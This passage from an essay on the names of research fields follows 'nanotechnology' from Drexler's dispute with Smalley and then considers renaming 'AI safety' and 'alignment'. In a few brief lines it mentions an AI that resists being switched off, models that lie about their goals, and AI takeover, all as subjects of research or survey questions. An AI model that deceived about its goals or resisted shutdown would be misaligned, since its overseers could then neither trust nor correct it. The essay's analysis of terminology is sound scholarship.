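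Once the word "nanotechnology" brought in funding, it mattered who could use it. According to Rip and Voß, supporters of the new mainstream had to exclude Drexler's project, and calling the project "science fiction" became common. Drexler's most prominent opponent was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who had campaigned for a national programme. Smalley had first become interested in nanotechnology when he read Drexler's book.

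Drexler and Smalley exchanged letters in a chemistry magazine in December 2003. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need fingers to hold atoms, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that his assemblers would have no such fingers, since they would position whole molecules, as enzymes do. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, where they could not make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler said he meant something more like a factory, with conveyors and no enzymes. Smalley accused him of living in "a pretend world" and argued that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction.

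Drexler and Smalley were disagreeing about chemistry, but what they meant by "nanotechnology" also affected the stakes. Smalley feared that talk of dangerous self-replicating machines would turn the public against nanotechnology. Drexler's use of the word included those machines, so by his definition anyone afraid of them was afraid of nanotechnology. Smalley used the word for research like his own and thought the machines were impossible, so to him the public would be afraid of something else with the same name.

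Drexler changed his terminology several times. Since the early 1990s he had called his own goal "molecular manufacturing". In October 2003 he advised a working group of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to let "nanotechnology" mean whatever most people used it to mean. He thought this would help because the word now covered ordinary computer chips, which made sweeping fears of nanotechnology absurd. He proposed "zettatechnology" for his original idea because "zetta-" means 10²¹, roughly the number of designed parts that an object made by molecular manufacturing might contain.

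Ten years later, Drexler's book *Radical Abundance* used another name, "atomically precise manufacturing" (APM). The historian McCray (2013) introduced the new name with the words "wait for it" in *The Once & Future Nano King*. According to notes of a conversation with Drexler published by the funder Open Philanthropy (2015), APM is roughly the same as molecular manufacturing, and people often associate it with "molecular nanotechnology" and "nanotechnology", though "nanotechnology" now often refers to substantially unrelated work. A newcomer therefore has to learn at least three other names to follow the history of APM.

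Drexler's supporters thought he had lost research money as well as his meaning of "nanotechnology". The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that when politicians in Washington discussed the industrial potential of nanotechnology, they were thinking of molecular manufacturing, not "stain-free nano-pants". A later article in the magazine said that none of the federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says more cautiously that most of it was for other goals. If the claim about politicians is right, Drexler's meaning of the word helped raise the money and the broader meaning determined who received it. But the magazine was sympathetic to Drexler, and it is hard to know what politicians were thinking.

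The change in the meaning of "nanotechnology" can't be the only reason Drexler went without funding. Officials who agreed with Smalley's chemical objections wouldn't have paid for assemblers under any name. Drexler also had a separate name for his work, "molecular manufacturing", years before the NNI existed. Its meaning stayed clear, and hardly anyone else tried to claim it, but it didn't bring him the money.

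### Why vagueness pays

Rip and Voß call "nanotechnology" an umbrella term, meaning one that connects many kinds of research with something society wants. They describe a process much like a market. Scientists need a reason for the public to pay for the research they want to do. Officials have budgets and want to fund research that looks relevant to public problems. If a name appeals to both sides, scientists put it in their proposals and officials put it in their programmes. Each side's use of the name then gives the other more reason to use it.

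This requires some vagueness. Mihail Roco, who advised the National Science Foundation on nanotechnology, organised a meeting of federal agencies in 1997 that led to the National Nanotechnology Initiative. He talked about nanotechnology in general and a third industrial revolution, without favouring any particular field. A narrower definition would have given some agencies and disciplines no reason to join him. Kurath lists scholars who criticised nanotechnology as an "empty signifier" and a "funding strategy".

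Scientists gain freedom at first, but officials later ask what they got for their money. A Dutch nanotechnology programme began in 2003 with basic research that had some possible applications. Its successor had to connect much of its research with energy, water, health and food, and politicians pressed it to spend 15% of its budget on risk-related research. A vague promise can also survive bad results. When projects to build the "information superhighway" of the 1990s failed, governments blamed the particular circumstances and invested in more.

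A single name can also make different things look alike. The European Commission began to write "nanotechnologies", in the plural, partly because the singular caused problems in debates about risk and regulation. A tennis racquet reinforced with tiny particles and a drug that targets tumours don't pose the same dangers. Nobody seems to have tried this small change with "AI safety".

"AI safety" fits the description of an umbrella term quite well. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, researchers got money and access to models, while ministers got a subject on which they could lead the world. But the arrangement also let ministers later decide what the name covered, or remove it.

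But Drexler's case is only a warning about what can happen, and people worried about extinction have done much better than he did. The field that adopted his word, "nanotechnology", excluded him, whereas the British institute still studies loss of control and funds alignment research.

Research on sustainability, the other case that Rip and Voß examine, may be a closer parallel. Several names competed, including "sustainability science", "global change research" and "earth system science", and none became dominant. Different sponsors still funded research under different names. This suggests that a field can get funding without an agreed name, though newcomers may find it harder to see that the research belongs together.

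### The argument for renaming

People who want to change a name usually rely on four premises, though they seldom state them all:

1. Audiences infer what an organisation or field does from its name.
2. When they infer the wrong thing, it loses support or somebody makes a mistake.
3. People would understand a new name correctly for long enough to matter.
4. The gain would be greater than the cost of switching.

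The first premise has the best support. Langer and colleagues showed that people form different impressions from a name alone, at least when they know little else. The name matters most where people see nothing else, as in a headline or a list of grants, and least to somebody who has read a page about the work. Whether people infer the *wrong* thing has to be tested separately for each name, but the test is easy. *Appendix C* of a survey of Americans by GovAI, a group that studies AI governance, describes a suitable method. Each respondent saw one term, chosen at random from "AI", "automation", "machine learning" and "robotics", and said which applications they thought used it. Somebody could show people "AI safety" or "AI security" in the same way and ask whether the name covers biased hiring software, a stolen model or an AI that resists being switched off.

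The second premise combines two claims. The evidence that ambiguous words cause mistakes is decent. One word could have changed the result of Lee's study, and the apparent rise in researchers' support for AI safety between 2016 and the later survey may come from a different definition. The evidence that a misleading name reduces support is much weaker. Muehlhauser's evidence was a story about one researcher, and the experiments measured trust or popularity, not donations or job applications. The claim is plausible, but an organisation that relies on it is guessing.

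The usual objection to the third premise is that any term will be watered down once it becomes mainstream. This happened to "AI safety" and then to "alignment", which gives the objection a good deal of support. Drexler's meaning of "nanotechnology" remained the best known for about 14 years. For "AI alignment", about eight years passed between MIRI's 2014 agenda and OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, though Christiano had already narrowed the term by then.

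However, a name doesn't have to last forever to be worth adopting. Suppose a clearer name brings a benefit of *g* a year and stays clear for *T* years, and switching to it takes a one-time effort of *c*, measured in the same units. A group that switches every *T* years gains *g* − *c*/*T* a year on average, so switching is worthwhile if *gT* is greater than *c*. Nobody can measure *g* with any precision, but the objection only gives a reason to expect a small *T*, which rules out switching only if *c* is large relative to *g*.

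Another problem with the objection is that some terms are more likely to drift than others, because people borrow a word mainly when they gain something from it. Scientists relabelled their work "nanotechnology" after the word began to attract funding. They had no such reason to borrow "molecular manufacturing", and nobody has one to borrow "notkilleveryoneism". If people choose a new name hoping that it will become respectable and attract money, the better it does, the sooner others will want it. People who only want to understand each other can avoid this by choosing an ugly name, which they can keep for decades.

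An official definition can slow changes in a name's meaning. The NNI's range of 1 to 100 nanometres was clear enough for a funding agency to apply, and it helped the broad sense of "nanotechnology" to last. But an agency will choose a definition that suits its own purposes. Drexler could have accepted a stable definition of "nanotechnology", but the one that lasted was not his.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on who is changing names. Changing is fairly easy for an organisation, and the Singularity Institute even had a buyer for its old name. In a field, the old and new names may coexist for years, so newcomers must learn both, and a search for either will miss part of the literature. These problems grow with each change, as they did for readers of Drexler. The climate experiment also suggests that people may care less about something whose name they don't recognise.

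The argument is strongest for a small organisation with evidence that the people it needs to reach misunderstand its name. It is weakest for a whole field with a familiar name, where even a better name may only add to the list of names in use.

### Five possible responses

Renaming isn't the only answer to a word that has changed its meaning. The table compares it with four others.

| Response | Example | Main cost | Best use |
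|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the word and define it | Chalmers on "singularity" | Only people who read the definition benefit | Papers, surveys, contracts and laws |
| Add a qualifier | "Intent alignment" | People leave the qualifier out | Discussions where several senses are in use |
| Replace the word | "Molecular manufacturing" | The new name is unfamiliar and separates old work from new | A misleading name that few people use or that one body controls |
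| Choose a general name | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Newcomers learn little from it | Organisations that expect their work to change |
| Describe the work without a label | "The risk of extinction from AI" | Descriptions are long and make poor search terms | Speeches, public statements and requests for money |

Keeping a word and defining it is the easiest response, and it is more effective than it looks if people have to read the definition. Somebody answering Field's survey or a judge applying a statute will see what "AGI" or "superintelligence" is supposed to mean, but somebody reading the word in a headline won't. An author who keeps a disputed word should therefore define it where it first appears rather than assume that readers already know the definition.

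A qualifier is useful only as long as people keep using it. Christiano's "intent" is short and excludes something definite, so researchers have mostly kept using it. Drexler received his doctorate in "molecular nanotechnology" in 1991, but Open Philanthropy later described that term as broad and less well defined than "molecular manufacturing". Adding a word doesn't make a term precise if people disagree about what the word rules out, which is also a problem with "existential".

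Replacing a name needs stronger evidence than the first two responses do, because it's harder to reverse. An organisation could first ask twenty people from its intended audience what they think the current name means, and ask another twenty about the proposed replacement. This wouldn't detect small differences, but it would show whether most people think "Beneficial Architectures Research" is about buildings.

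A general name suits an organisation that people usually hear about from somebody who can explain it. It is less suitable for a field, whose name has to show what the field includes and excludes. Choosing a vague name may also be dishonest if the vagueness brings in money. A reasonable test is whether the funder would still pay after hearing exactly what the money is for. The nanotechnology programme failed this test if politicians believed they were paying for molecular manufacturing. An AI company would also fail it if it asked a government for "alignment" money to make its chatbot more polite, and the government thought the money was for preventing a takeover.

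The last response, to describe the work instead of naming it, is less common than it should be. In the discussion of Krueger's analysis of "alignment", one participant suggested that researchers say what technical work they do and use "existential safety" only for the problem that motivates them. "I test whether models lie about their goals" is longer than "I work on alignment", but a stranger can understand it and a colleague can disagree with it. It also doesn't matter to the listener whether the speaker prefers Christiano's definition or Yudkowsky's. Descriptions can't replace names everywhere, because departments need names and students need search terms. People who use a description often enough will also shorten it into a new name, whose meaning can change too.
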